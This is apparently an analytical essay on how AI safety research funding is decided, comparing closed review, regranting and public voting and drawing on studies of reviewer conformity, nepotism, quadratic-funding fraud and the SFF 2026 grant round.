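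When regrantors didn't know people well, they asked around. Thomas Larsen gave $40,000 to a team after several people he trusted recommended it. Becker wrote that colleagues had influenced him "extremely heavily" on Lyptus. These regrantors could act alone, but they relied on references, as a closed fund does. A regrantor's reach extends to friends of friends, but someone none of them know is no better off than someone unknown to Coefficient.

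A grantmaker can reasonably fund someone they know, since supervising a researcher for six months reveals more than any application form can. Whether the grantee was an unknown find depends on whether other funders knew them too.

Hobbhahn's largest grant suggests that unknown people are hard to find even for someone who is looking. He had wanted to fund individuals working on scheming, in which AI systems secretly pursue their own goals. But in December 2025 he gave $25,000, about half of his remaining budget, to Lightcone, and said it wasn't the kind of thing he had meant to fund. He may have been short of time, or few good individuals may have asked for funding.

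Newcomers are more evident among the smallest grants. Ryan Kidd paid for a student to present at a conference, a researcher to travel from China, and visitors to attend New Zealand's first AI safety conference. His eight grants for travel and conferences in that cycle totaled about $10,500, less than 1% of what regrantors gave.

Closed funds report even less about which grantees were new. In *A qualitative case for LTFF*, the Long-Term Future Fund described itself as one of the only funders that comprehensively supported early-stage researchers outside the major AI companies, people changing careers, and "weirder" projects. The piece was an appeal for donations, and it listed these types of people without giving the number who were new. If the description was accurate, the fund's decline in 2025 and closure in 2026 hurt newcomers more than its modest budget suggests.

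According to an estimate in the same appeal, $1 million pays for about ten years of one person's work. At that rate, BlueDot's average Rapid Grant of $7,200 covers less than four weeks of work. BlueDot has probably funded more strangers than any other funder in the field, but most of them will soon need another grant.

The table shows who picked each process's success stories and what they can be compared with.

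| Process | Success story | Who picked the story | What it can be compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed review | MATS, Theorem | The funder, after the project had done well | No full list of results from the same funder |
| Regranting | Robert Long, Timaeus | The regrantor or Manifund, after the project had done well | 331 public grants that nobody seems to have followed up |
| Public round | None yet | Nobody | 33 grants and 548 unfunded applications, all too recent |
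| Impact certificates | Max Morawski's workshops | Astral Codex Ten, in a report on the whole trial | The other 17 projects, most of which lost money |

Only Morawski's story also reports the failures. The stories from closed review and regranting show that each process can find someone good, but not how often it does or whether another process would have found the same person. Alexander's impression that ACX grantees with obvious credentials usually did better suggests that reviewers may be partly right to discount unknown names.

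Funders could collect better evidence than anecdotes with almost no extra effort. Before paying each grant, the decision-maker could record whether they already knew the applicant and whether another safety funder had ever funded that person. After a few hundred grants, funders could see which process funds more strangers and whether those strangers do any worse.

### The complaint about ambitious research

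Some researchers worry less that unknown people will be overlooked than that difficult problems will be. In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, Braun complained that jobs and funding are "biased against research ambition" and thanked people who had taken risks on ambitious work that hadn't succeeded. He mostly meant attempts to solve fundamental problems, such as explaining why neural networks learn what they do.

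Several people disagreed about the funding. One accepted that jobs at AI companies pull people towards whatever seems important now, but didn't see the same pressure from funders. They pointed out that Steven Byrnes, one of Braun's examples, had funding. Braun replied that Byrnes could probably earn more than ten times as much at an AI company for less ambitious work. No review process will fix that difference in pay, since a grant would have to be much larger to compete.

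Another reply described a shortage of qualified reviewers, which the choice of process does affect. Its writer thought that only a few dozen people could seriously evaluate many ambitious proposals, and that these people have strong opinions and research of their own to do. A public page would let any of them volunteer a comment, and a regranting budget would let one of them act on their own judgment. But neither would give them more time, and regranting budgets won't help someone whose approach they all dislike.

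A grantmaker at Coefficient replied that the organization had made about $40 million in grants for ambitious technical work over the previous year, more than SFF spends in total, and wanted to make more. This makes it hard to argue that funders ignore ambition, but the grantmaker added that it doesn't settle whether they still discourage it at the margin.

The figure is much weaker evidence about unknown people. It counted only researchers who were using mathematical methods to make AI safer with a high degree of assurance and who were "very familiar" with the literature on LessWrong. A mathematician with a promising approach who had never read the site would not have counted, however ambitious the work.

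## Whether reviewers conform when they see each other's views

Reviewers who read one another's comments as they arrive may conform to the earlier ones, so a funder who asks nine people about an unknown applicant may get only two or three independent opinions.

People may move towards an opinion they have seen because they think its author knows something they don't, or because they dislike being the odd one out. *A normative theory of luck* calls these the informational and normative aspects of social influence. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments of the 1950s, some people disliked being the odd one out enough to give answers they could see were wrong. *Social Influence among Experts*, by Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues, reports that some of them later said they hadn't wanted to spoil the results or make the others angry. A funder can relieve that pressure by letting people review anonymously,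 but anonymous reviewers will still learn from the opinions they see.

### How a few comments can settle the outcome

An informational cascade starts when it makes sense for someone to ignore their own judgment and copy the people who acted before them. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that this can happen among rational people who don't mind disagreeing.

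Suppose half of all proposals are good, and each reviewer has a 70% chance of judging a proposal correctly. The reviewers post their verdicts in turn, and everyone can see the earlier ones. If the second reviewer privately disagrees with the first, the evidence is evenly balanced, and we assume reviewers go with their own view in a tie. If the first two verdicts agree, a third reviewer who privately disagrees should still copy them, because each is as reliable as the third reviewer's own judgment. The third verdict is then the same whatever the third reviewer privately thinks, so later reviewers learn nothing from it. The fourth reviewer is in the same position as the third and also copies, as does everyone after that.

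The first two reviewers are both right 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and both wrong 9% of the time. In the other 42% of cases, their verdicts cancel out, and the third and fourth reviewers in effect start again. The group settles on the wrong verdict about 16% of the time (0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49)). On average, copying starts after three or four comments, however many people comment later.

| Number of reviewers | Majority is wrong if they judge independently | Majority is wrong if they comment in turn |
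|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 22% |
| 5 | 16% | 18% |
| 9 | 10% | 16% |
| 25 | 2% | 16% |

Three reviewers lose nothing by commenting in turn, because the third vote matters only when the first two disagree, and then the third reviewer uses their own judgment. With 25 reviewers, the group loses nearly everything the extra reviewers could have contributed. Public comments are therefore most vulnerable to conformity when many people comment.

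The exact figures depend on the assumptions. Bikhchandani and colleagues assume that an undecided reviewer tosses a coin, which raises the error rate to about 25%. The column for independent reviewers also understates their error rate, because people with the same training tend to make the same mistakes even if they never see each other's comments.

Who goes first also matters. Suppose everyone knows that the first reviewer is right 71% of the time, slightly more often than the rest. Every later reviewer should then copy the first, so the group is wrong 29% of the time. If the first reviewer is instead slightly worse than the rest, and right 69% of the time, the second uses their own judgment, and the group is wrong only about 20% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that it may be better for the least expert people to go first, though they doubt this would happen spontaneously.

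The paper's example is a manuscript that one journal after another rejects, with each referee knowing about the earlier rejections. Only rejections can build up like this, because the first acceptance ends the search. An applicant who tells a fund that two others have already said no may face the same problem, even if those two declined only because they were short of staff.

Cascades are also easy to break, because they rest on so few opinions. A little new public evidence can break one, such as a comment from someone who has already tried the proposed experiment. In the model, people see only each other's verdicts. If reviewers also reported their private opinions, later readers could add these up, and enough private doubts would reverse the verdict. Publishing reviewers' reasoned comments is therefore much safer than publishing only a count of endorsements.

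### Votes on a website and guesses in a laboratory

*Social influence bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) tested how the first vote on a comment affects later votes on a news site similar to Reddit. The experiment randomly gave some comments a false up-vote and others a false down-vote. It covered 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News. A false up-vote made the next reader 32% more likely to rate the comment favourably and raised the comment's final rating by 25% on average. False down-votes also attracted more down-votes, but other readers outvoted them.

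The herding also depended on the topic, appearing under politics, business, and culture and society, but not under economics or IT. Nobody has tested whether AI safety proposals are more like the first group of topics or the second. Duncan Watts, who studies social influence and wasn't involved in the study, suggested that the site's users may simply have been inclined to be positive. The same may be true on a funding page, where supporters have more reason to write than critics do.

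A comment on a news site has no correct rating, so the experiment can't show whether herding made the ratings less accurate. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues used questions with known answers, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy. They put 144 students in separate cubicles, in groups of 12, and paid them for accuracy. Each student answered every question five times and, between rounds, saw everyone's estimates, only the average, or nothing. When students saw other estimates, their own moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group's combined estimate didn't become significantly more accurate.

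This can happen because the squared error of a group's average equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their guesses, an identity that Lorenz and colleagues use. Suppose the true value is 10 and three people guess 4, 8 and 12. Their average is 8, which has a squared error of 4, while their individual squared errors average 14.7. After seeing one another's guesses, they change them to 7, 8 and 9. Their individual squared errors then average 4.7, but the group's average is still 8. Someone looking at the new guesses would also wrongly conclude that the answer lies between 7 and 9.

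So seeing other people's estimates can improve individual judgments without improving the group's, which helps explain more encouraging experiments. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, a study of online guessing games, participants' median error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 on a 100-point scale after they saw others' guesses. *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* (Jayles, Sire and Kurvers, 2021) also found that accuracy improved, by similar amounts whether people saw every estimate or only the average. Groups sometimes improve too. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and concluded that the effect depends on how people's first guesses are distributed and how far a few people dominate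 the network.

A regrantor who decides alone should read everyone else's opinions first, because only the accuracy of that one decision matters. A funder who plans to average several reviewers' scores has much more to lose by letting the reviewers see each other's scores.

### Grant reviewers who saw other scores

Experts with long reviewing experience might be harder to sway than students. Teplitskiy and colleagues tested this in a 2017 competition for three-page research ideas, run with Harvard Medical School. They asked 277 medical faculty members to score 47 proposals from 1 to 8. Most reviewers then saw a range of scores that the team had invented and attributed to other reviewers. They could change their own scores, but only the original scores counted towards the awards.

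After seeing each other's scores, reviewers changed their own in 47% of cases, usually by one point, and all but one of the changes went towards the scores they had seen. In a small comparison group that saw no other scores, nobody changed theirs. The reviewers didn't know one another's identities, so fear of disagreeing in public is an unlikely explanation. They saw only numbers, so no new argument could have persuaded them.

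Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Conservatism Gets Funded*, combined this experiment with one in a second competition, which offered five awards of up to $50,000, about the size of many early-stage safety grants. Reviewers who saw scores lower than their own lowered theirs by 0.76 points on average, while those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.45. In the second competition, reviewers had to explain why they changed or kept their scores. Those who had seen lower scores wrote more about the proposal itself, often pointing out weaknesses. Those who had seen higher scores were more likely to say they were confident in their first judgment.

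The evidence is weaker that low scores influence reviewers more than high ones when everything else is equal. Reviewers who gave the top score could see only lower scores, and those who gave the bottom score could see only higher ones, so Lane and colleagues could randomly assign lower or higher scores only to reviewers who had scored in the middle. For those middle scores, the average drop was 0.63 points and the average rise was 0.56, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap widened again, to 0.91 against 0.51, when they compared different reviews by the same person, but those estimates are imprecise.

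The difference is clearest at the extremes. In the first competition, reviewers lowered very high scores 64% of the time but raised very low ones only 24% of the time. This hurts projects that divide opinion. Suppose a safe project gets two scores of 5, and a strange one gets an 8 and a 2. Both average 5. If the strange project's reviewers see each other's scores and change their own by one point at those rates, its expected average falls to 4.8. The safe project's reviewers already agree, so they have no reason to change their scores. Even a gap of 0.2 points may decide the outcome when a funder can pay for only 6% of applications.

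Influence was also unequal. Women changed their scores about 13 percentage points more often than men, and the most-cited tenth of reviewers changed theirs about 24 points less often than others. If reviewers' scores converge, they will therefore tend to converge on the views of the most-cited reviewer. This is a problem unless highly cited reviewers are more accurate. They were no more accurate than anyone else in this study, although its only measure of accuracy was closeness to the average of the other reviewers' scores.

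False votes on the news site mainly raised ratings, whereas seeing other people's scores seems, if anything, to have led grant reviewers to lower their own. If safety funding follows the same pattern, public endorsements will tend to make popular proposals look too good, and experts who compare scores in private will tend to be too hard on proposals that one of them loves. But the news site and grant review are very different settings, and nobody has tested either prediction on a safety funder.

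### Panels that talk behind closed doors

Closed review hides opinions from the public, but panel members can still influence one another. In *Your comments are meaner than your score*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) assembled four panels from 42 experienced NIH reviewers to assess applications from the same pool. In each panel, three reviewers studied an application in advance and announced their scores, and then the whole panel discussed it for about 15 minutes.

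NIH review procedure encourages panel members to conform to the assigned reviewers' scores. After the discussion, the three assigned reviewers announce their final scores, and everyone else records a score privately. But the panel expects the private scores to fall between the lowest and highest announced scores, and anyone who goes outside that range is supposed to tell the others.

Slides by Carnes and Pier report agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Before discussion, agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, it was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between panels. Each panel had come close to a consensus, but other panels didn't share it.

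Some of this convergence may be harmless. The title of the 2017 paper is an example of "score calibration talk", in which reviewers discuss whether a score matches the criticisms behind it. If one panel decides that a few minor weaknesses deserve a 2 and another decides on a 3, their scores will differ even if they think equally well of the science. That wouldn't harm a funder with only one panel, since all its applicants face the same standard. Panels that did more score calibration talk converged more, but a sample of four panels is weak evidence about the cause.

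Still, discussion didn't make scores more reliable in a larger comparison that Pier and colleagues recount. The Academy of Finland randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels that assessed the same 65 applications.

Discussion may not change many decisions either. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that it changes whether a proposal is funded in only 10% to 13% of cases. So panel discussion probably does less harm than the agreement figures suggest, and less good than its defenders hope. Most predictably, it makes reviewers look more certain. A fund whose members talk until they agree, as the Long-Term Future Fund's did in 2019, shouldn't treat their agreement as further evidence that a project is good.

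### Whether signing makes reviewers less candid

The experiments with anonymous reviewers can't show how reviewers behave when applicants or the public will know who wrote the criticism. In 1999, Susan van Rooyen and her colleagues at the BMJ, a medical journal, asked randomly chosen reviewers to reveal their identities to authors. According to ASAPbio, which promotes open publishing in biology, this had no important effect on the quality of the reviews, the recommendations or the time reviewers took, but significantly more reviewers declined to take part.

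The BMJ then adopted signed reviews and later tested whether publishing them made a difference, in a trial with 471 reviewers (Van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans, 2010, *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers that their signed reviews might...*). Publication had no important effect on quality, according to *Open peer review* (2011), a summary by EASE, an association of science editors. But publication may have reduced the number of willing reviewers and made reviews take longer to write.

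A trial at the *British Journal of Psychiatry* was slightly more favourable to signing. Of 322 reviewers, 245 agreed to sign, and signed reports scored about 5.5% higher for quality, according to *Retrospective analysis of the quality of reports by author-suggested and non-author-suggested reviewers*. But Walsh and colleagues, who ran the trial, also found that reviewers who signed were more likely to recommend publication, as one would expect if signing makes people kinder. The BMJ trial didn't find this difference.

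Journals can also publish reviews without naming the reviewers. In 2019, Giangiacomo Bravo and colleagues examined 18,525 reviews from five Elsevier journals before and during a trial of publishing reviews. Publication didn't significantly change reviewers' willingness to take part, their recommendations or their speed. Reviewers could choose whether to sign, but only about 8% did. This suggests that reviewers mind being named much more than having their reviews published.

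Overall, the trials weaken the argument that public review ruins criticism. The main drawback is that fewer people take part, which is a bigger problem for a comment page than for a journal. A journal's editor notices when a reviewer declines and asks somebody else, but nobody notices when a critic decides not to comment on a public proposal. The remaining comments then look more favourable than informed opinion is.

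The trials are also less relevant to confidential references because they tested criticism of manuscripts, not of people. Rating a review's quality also doesn't show what the reviewer chose to leave out. AI safety is a small field, so the applicant may later review the critic's own proposal. *The academic impact of Open Science* describes a simulation in which naming reviewers made peer review worse when they competed for status. Its creators called the results "only abstract and highly hypothetical", but the simulated conditions seem similar to those in AI safety.

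### Conformity on the funding platforms

No one seems to have measured herding on any AI safety funding platform. Boudreau's *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (2026) describes the experimental research as limited even for ordinary scientific review. Each platform's rules do show where conformity could arise.

The three reviewers in the grantmaking.ai round could see one another's scores. If they behaved like the people in the cascade model, this did little harm, because three reviewers are too few to lose much by copying. The harm could have been greater if all three had read the same enthusiastic comment before forming a view, because they would have shared its mistakes. Their three endorsements would then have been little better evidence for a project than the comment alone.

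The regrantors who followed Evan Hubinger in funding Timaeus on Manifund behaved much like people in the model who follow an expert. This was reasonable, but a later funder should have counted their support as little more than one opinion.

Donors on Manifund also have reasons to follow others that are unrelated to quality, such as preferring a project that is already close to its minimum funding target. Others hold back, hoping somebody else will pay. *Social information decreases giving in late-stage fundraising campaigns* found, on a real fundraising site and in experiments, that information about other donors can reduce giving when a campaign is near its goal. A list of donors is therefore poor evidence of either herding or quality.

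The Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process protects unusual projects from averaging, but evaluators can still conform to each other's views. In the earlier example, Project Z received $100,000 because Ana loved it, even though Ben thought it worthless. Ben can't veto Z in the software, but his criticism at the evaluators' meetings could persuade Ana to lower her values for it. If she halved them, Z would receive only $50,000, and if she cut them to 3 or less, it would receive nothing. That would be a good outcome if Ben had found a real flaw, but a bad one if Ana only felt foolish for being alone in supporting Z.

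On Lightcone Commons, donors can herd by following the same evaluator. Suppose ten donors give equal amounts, and six follow Ana, two follow Ben and two decide for themselves. An applicant then faces only four separate judgments, and Ana's directs 60% of the money. Each of her six followers may have chosen her for good reasons without checking how many others had done the same. The platform could reduce this problem by showing donors how much money each evaluator already directs.

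### When following someone is the right choice

Misha Teplitskiy, who led the first Harvard experiment, said in Times Higher Education's *Reviewers change their mind after hearing from ‘peers’*, however, that it is generally good to take other opinions into account, especially those of serious experts. Deference becomes herding when people copy an opinion without a good reason to trust it, or when someone counts the copied opinions as new evidence.

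Suppose a former supervisor rates an applicant 8 out of 10, with a typical error of one point. Two strangers read the application, and each would independently rate it 4, with a typical error of two points. If the three reviewers' errors are unrelated, the best estimate weights each rating by one divided by the square of its typical error. The supervisor's rating gets a weight of 1 and each stranger's gets ¼, so the estimate is (8 + 1 + 1) / 1.5, or about 6.7.

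Suppose the three reviewers post their ratings in turn. The first stranger sees the supervisor's 8, justifiably gives it more weight than their own 4, and posts 7.2. The second stranger sees the 8 and the 7.2, mistakes them for two independent, well-informed opinions, and also posts 7.2. The funder sees three ratings that average about 7.5 and can't tell that both strangers had doubts.

But a simple average of separately collected ratings would have been 5.3, even further from the best estimate. Keeping reviewers independent helps only if the funder then gives more weight to those who know more. The funder should also give extra weight to people who are likely to make different mistakes, such as experts from another field. The reviewers in the Harvard experiment didn't give other fields extra weight. They changed their scores about equally often whether the other scores supposedly came from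 their own discipline or a different one.

To combine opinions properly, a funder needs to know what each reviewer thought before hearing from the others, and whose opinions they relied on afterwards. Some regrantors already disclose whom they relied on. Joel Becker acknowledged that his colleagues influenced his Lyptus Research grant, which gave later donors a reason not to count it as a wholly separate vote. Those donors would have learned more if he had also recorded what he thought of Lyptus before he asked anyone.

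## Which process is harder to capture

Joel Becker's colleagues presumably just wanted to help him find a good project, but other people who influence funding decisions stand to gain from them. Donors may pay only for work that suits their politics or investments, and insiders may fund their colleagues. AI companies and their staff may steer money away from work that goes against the companies' interests. Applicants may organise votes or learn to write what the judges like. Closed review is most exposed to donors and insiders, because outsiders can't see what they do. Public voting is most exposed to organised applicants, and company money can influence any process.

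### Reviewers who know the applicant

The best-known evidence on favoritism toward insiders comes from *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review* (1997). Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold went to court for the scores that the Swedish Medical Research Council had given to 114 applicants for postdoctoral fellowships, and the court ruled that the scores were public documents. Wennerås and Wold then compared each applicant's score for scientific competence with the applicant's publications. Applicants with a tie to a committee member scored about 0.2 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 4, than equally productive applicants without one. Men had a similar advantage over women. Each advantage was worth about as much as three extra papers in *Nature* or *Science*.

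The council already barred committee members from scoring applicants they had ties to, but the other members still gave those applicants higher scores.

Ulf Sandström and Martin Hällsten repeated the study with applications from 2004. Their *Persistent nepotism in peer-review* (2008) found that women now scored about 10% higher than comparable men, but applicants with a tie to a reviewer still got a bonus of about 15%. The two studies measured scores and publications differently, so the sizes of the effects aren't directly comparable. Still, after the first study embarrassed the council, it apparently changed how it treated women but not how it treated applicants with ties to reviewers.

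Some of that bonus may have been deserved, since a colleague may know good things about an applicant that a publication list doesn't show. Danielle Li, who also co-wrote the large NIH study of scores and citations, tried to separate knowledge from favouritism in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017). In about 100,000 NIH applications, she counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work. Permanent committee members have more influence than temporary ones, so she compared applicants who had the same number of close reviewers but different numbers of permanent members among them. Applicants have often done much of the work before they apply, so she could judge even rejected proposals by the applicant's papers on the same subject that came out soon after the review.

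Li found that each additional permanent committee member close to an applicant's area raised the applicant's chance of funding by roughly 2%, whatever the quality of the work. But committees were also better at telling good applications from bad ones when members knew the area. This slightly outweighed the bias, so replacing close reviewers with impartial ones would have made the funded research a little worse.

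A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose 100 people from a reviewer's own circle apply, and half of their projects are good. The reviewer approves 90% of the good projects and, out of loyalty, 30% of the bad ones. That makes 60 grants, 45 of them for good projects. A reviewer from another field approves 60% of the good projects and 40% of the bad ones, which makes 50 grants, 30 of them for good projects. Replacing the insider with the outsider cuts the share of grants that go to good projects from 75% to 60%. But the insider also gives the circle ten more grants than the outsider would, and if the budget is fixed, that money comes from people who know nobody on the committee.

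A citation is a much weaker tie than a friendship or a shared employer, so Li's result doesn't show that every conflict is acceptable. It applies best to researchers who review work in their own small field. AI safety has few qualified reviewers, and a strict ban on conflicts would exclude many of them.

The more practical worry is that outsiders often can't tell who the insiders are. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), Jaan Tallinn or an SFF adviser chooses the Speculators, and over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a speculation grant. Speculators therefore control who gets into the main round, and more than half of them are anonymous. Three of the twelve evaluators in the *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) were also anonymous. SFF's *Initiative Committee* page describes how Tallinn and two SFF advisers discuss ideas with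 two to five anonymous voters and make grants without any application.

Anonymity protects Speculators from lobbying and resentment by applicants, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether a Speculator approved a former colleague's project. SFF could disclose that the person who approved a grant had worked with the grantee, without naming that person.

### Fake accounts and real friends

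Public voting lets applicants capture a fund without knowing anyone inside it. Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software, mostly for the Ethereum network, has struggled with this since 2019 because it rewards projects for having many donors. Its formula is quadratic funding, which Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed in 2018. If donors give a project c₁, c₂, … cₙ dollars, the project's total is (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)², and a sponsor's matching pool pays the difference between that total and what the donors gave.

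One donor who gives $100 attracts no matching money, because (√100)² is 100. A hundred donors who give $1 each bring the project 100², or $10,000, of which the pool pays $9,900. The formula is meant for things like free software, which help many people a little but which each of them would rather someone else paid for. But one person who opens a hundred accounts and gives $1 from each gets the same $9,900 from the pool.

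Gitcoin's pools are limited, so it scales the matches down to fit. Suppose the pool holds $10,000 and an honest project with a hundred real donors competes with the project that has a hundred fake ones. Each gets $5,000. The fraudster has taken nearly half of the honest project's match and earned about $50 per fake account. If each account costs more than that to fake, an identity check will stop a fraudster who only wants money.

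Gitcoin introduced such a check, Gitcoin Passport, in 2022. It gives an account points for evidence that a real person owns it, such as established accounts on other sites, and Gitcoin has reduced or refused matching for accounts with too few points. Gitcoin has also searched for suspicious patterns after rounds and recalculated the matches without the accounts it flagged, which numbered in the thousands in some rounds. These defences made fraud harder, but nobody knows how much they stopped, because the fake accounts that Gitcoin missed don't appear in its counts. Honest donors who couldn't or wouldn't prove their identity also lost influence.

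Collusion is harder to stop because the donors are real. An applicant can ask a hundred friends to give $1 each and promise to pay them back. The matching formula expands to the sum of 2√(cᵢcⱼ) over every pair of donors, so a hundred donors of $1 make 4,950 pairs, each worth $2, which gives the $9,900 again. As a defence, Buterin proposed counting a pair for less if the same two people keep supporting the same projects, and Gitcoin has used versions of this rule. It makes repeated collusion less profitable, but it also penalises honest friends who like the same projects. Many small donors to AI safety read the same forums and know each other, so they would be hard to distinguish from colluders under this rule.

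Manifund avoids the problem in its ordinary proposals by counting only dollars. A hundred accounts that give $1 each count the same as one that gives $100, so fake accounts can make a project look popular but can't attract matching money. The grantmaking.ai round was safe because three invited judges made the main decisions. Optimism selects its voters in advance, so the danger is instead that whoever selects them could be captured.

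Private funders face a less visible form of the same pressure. A reader of Mowshowitz's post on Lightcone Commons asked whether it would be gaming the system to study the projects that effective altruists usually fund before applying. It's hard to say where sensible preparation ends and gaming begins. AI has also made polished applications easier to produce, and Manifund says Coefficient automatically filters out submissions to its call for founders if they appear to be AI-generated.

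A long application form discourages careless applicants, but it favours organisations with staff to fill it in. One of SFF's evaluators complained in *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026) that the fund's exceptionally long form puts off promising projects. SFF staff replied that a shorter form would bring in more low-effort submissions, which would compete with careful ones for attention. A commenter used to NIH applications of over 100 pages found SFF's form much easier. Newcomers to AI safety are more likely to compare it with BlueDot's form, which takes fifteen minutes.

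### What the donor won't fund

In a closed fund, the donor can overrule the experts without anyone outside hearing about it. Good Ventures, the foundation Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna use to fund Coefficient, told the organisation some time ago that it wasn't the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser confirmed this but rejected the much broader claim that the foundation avoided any policy work even slightly right of centre.

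He called the boundaries "somewhat fuzzy" and said they might move. He also said that Coefficient regularly recommends right-of-centre projects to other donors, and that his team had looked for such projects for years and lacked good ones, not money. That makes the limit less damaging than it sounds. But the shortage could also exist because founders had heard that the largest funder might not want them, and a fuzzy boundary will deter people on both sides of it.

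Donors are entitled to choose what they fund. One donor's limits matter most when other funders can't make up for them. Moskovitz now pays for a large part of three processes that would otherwise be alternatives. The evaluator who criticised SFF wrote that Good Ventures is often happy for other donors to stop supporting groups it fully funds and instead support good projects it won't fund. That works only if the other donors have different limits.

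Regranting lets more people choose which projects to fund, but donors still decide how much those people can spend. Manifund's open project pages are harder to capture, since any donor can fund a project even if every other donor dislikes it.

### SFF's 2026 round

SFF's 2026 main round shows how donors, evaluators, and Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC) can disagree about who decides. SFF is a brand for a set of grant rounds, and SFC runs the rounds and arranges the payments.

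The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) first announced the round with Tallinn as its only funder. Evaluators would work in three tracks. The Freedom Track was for projects that prevent concentrations of authority, the Fairness Track was for uses of AI that help disempowered people, and the Main Track covered both of these and everything else. Moskovitz then joined as a second funder. When SFF published the results on 30 September, the funding differed greatly from the plan. The final column gives the figures as of 15 October.

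| Track | Evaluators | Announced budget | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 6 | $10m to $20m | $13.49m |
| Freedom | 3 | $2m to $4m | $31.22m |
| Fairness | 3 | $2m to $4m | $8.02m |
| "Synthetic Mean Recommender" | None | None announced | $10.40m |
| Total | 12 | $14m to $28m | $63.13m |

Tallinn is paying $34.10 million of the total and Moskovitz $29.03 million. Adding the second funder roughly doubled what applicants could receive, a large benefit to weigh against the loss of independence. But SFF attributes about half of the money to a three-evaluator track that it had expected to be one of the smallest. Funders in the S-process decide how much weight each evaluator gets, so the reason may only be that they trusted those three. Applicants could not have known this when they applied.

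The dispute began before the results, over eligibility rules. *SFF is very suboptimal*, a post by one of the evaluators, says that SFF tried to introduce confusing ones, including some meant to avoid funding many "advocacy" projects. It says these rules wasted evaluators' time, left several groups of people uncertain, and might make SFF miss good grants. The evaluator also credited SFF with keeping its grants responsive to the funders' views, called the funding decisions "moderately good", and hoped that the funders would switch to Oliver Habryka's new platform if it proved better.

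On 9 September, SFC's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, largely agreed that the process had gone badly. Manifund quotes him as saying that it had "created confusion and uncertainty, backlash from some Evaluators, delays in grant decisions". SFC had also declined to arrange some grants that evaluators had recommended. SFC says it aims to avoid anyone whose messages call for violence, and any project that it expects to "inflame and coarsen" public debate about AI.

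The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) explains that SFC had also sought advice from outside organisations it trusted, all of which it had worked with or recommended for funding. Nine accepted, and SFC asked each to give a positive or negative opinion, or abstain, on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose balance of benefit and harm was in dispute. Four agreed to be named: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation.

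SFC first told Speculators and evaluators that the panel voted on grants and could approve or veto them. It now says that the panel only gives advice and that the mistake came from confusion inside SFC, for which Ashkie takes responsibility. Some of the backlash may have been about a veto that the panel was never supposed to have. However, SFC did have a veto, and it used the panel's opinions to decide when to apply it.

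There is a good argument for that veto. The S-process lets one enthusiastic evaluator fund a project over everyone else's objections, so without a veto nobody can stop a project that would hurt other people's work. SFC says it takes responsibility for the effects of the grants it helps arrange, and a company can reasonably refuse to help with something it considers harmful. SFC also consulted people working in the same area as the disputed grants, who are likely to be the best informed.

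But those organisations may compete with the applicants for money or influence. A group that lobbies quietly in Washington may know better than anyone whether a loud protest campaign will backfire, but it also has the most to gain if the campaign isn't funded. The NIH reviewers Li studied had the same mixture of knowledge and bias, but there researchers could measure which had the larger effect. Because five of the nine members are unnamed, an applicant can't object if one of those five is a rival.

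SFC keeps each organisation's opinions private so that organisations can speak freely, and tells evaluators only how many were for and against a project. But SFC's staff and the funders can see who said what, so an organisation that wants another grant from Tallinn or Moskovitz may be less frank about a project it thinks they like.

SFC's reasons are also hard to apply consistently. Most people could agree on whether a message advocates violence, but they will disagree about what coarsens public debate. A company that dislikes criticism could say that an accurate but angry report does so. SFC could have reduced the damage by publishing its rules before the April deadline. It could still publish the number of grants it refused and the reason for each, without naming the applicants.

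On 3 October, three days after the results, SFF publicly withdrew its recommendation for John Wentworth because of public statements it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". The funders would not pay the rest of the grant, though Wentworth kept a speculation grant that SFF had already paid.

The withdrawal can be defended on the same grounds as the veto. A grant is also to some extent an endorsement of its recipient, and SFF acted openly, under its own name, when it could have dropped the recommendation without announcing it. But in the notice, as Manifund quotes it, SFF objects to what Wentworth said and doesn't mention any fault in the research. Other applicants can't tell from it which statements would lose them a grant, so cautious ones will censor themselves more than SFF may have intended. Announcing a withdrawal publicly also makes it worse for the person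 who loses the grant, since every other funder can read the notice.

SFC expects to object to more AI grants and consult the panel more often if AI causes increasing chaos. So the question of who can stop a grant will probably come up again.

### Money from AI companies

Some of the field's main donors were among the first investors in Anthropic. Tallinn led its $124 million funding round in 2021. Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt (who funds Schmidt Sciences) and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now Macroscopic) also invested. Any donors who kept their shares have a financial interest in a company that their grantees may want to restrain.

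That interest doesn't determine how they give. Tallinn's published priorities for SFF include speed limits for AI, liability laws, off-switches and committees that could veto AI projects, all of which could make shares in AI companies less valuable. Outsiders can check how SFF gives because it publishes its grants. It's much harder to see which grants a donor with the same shares decided against.

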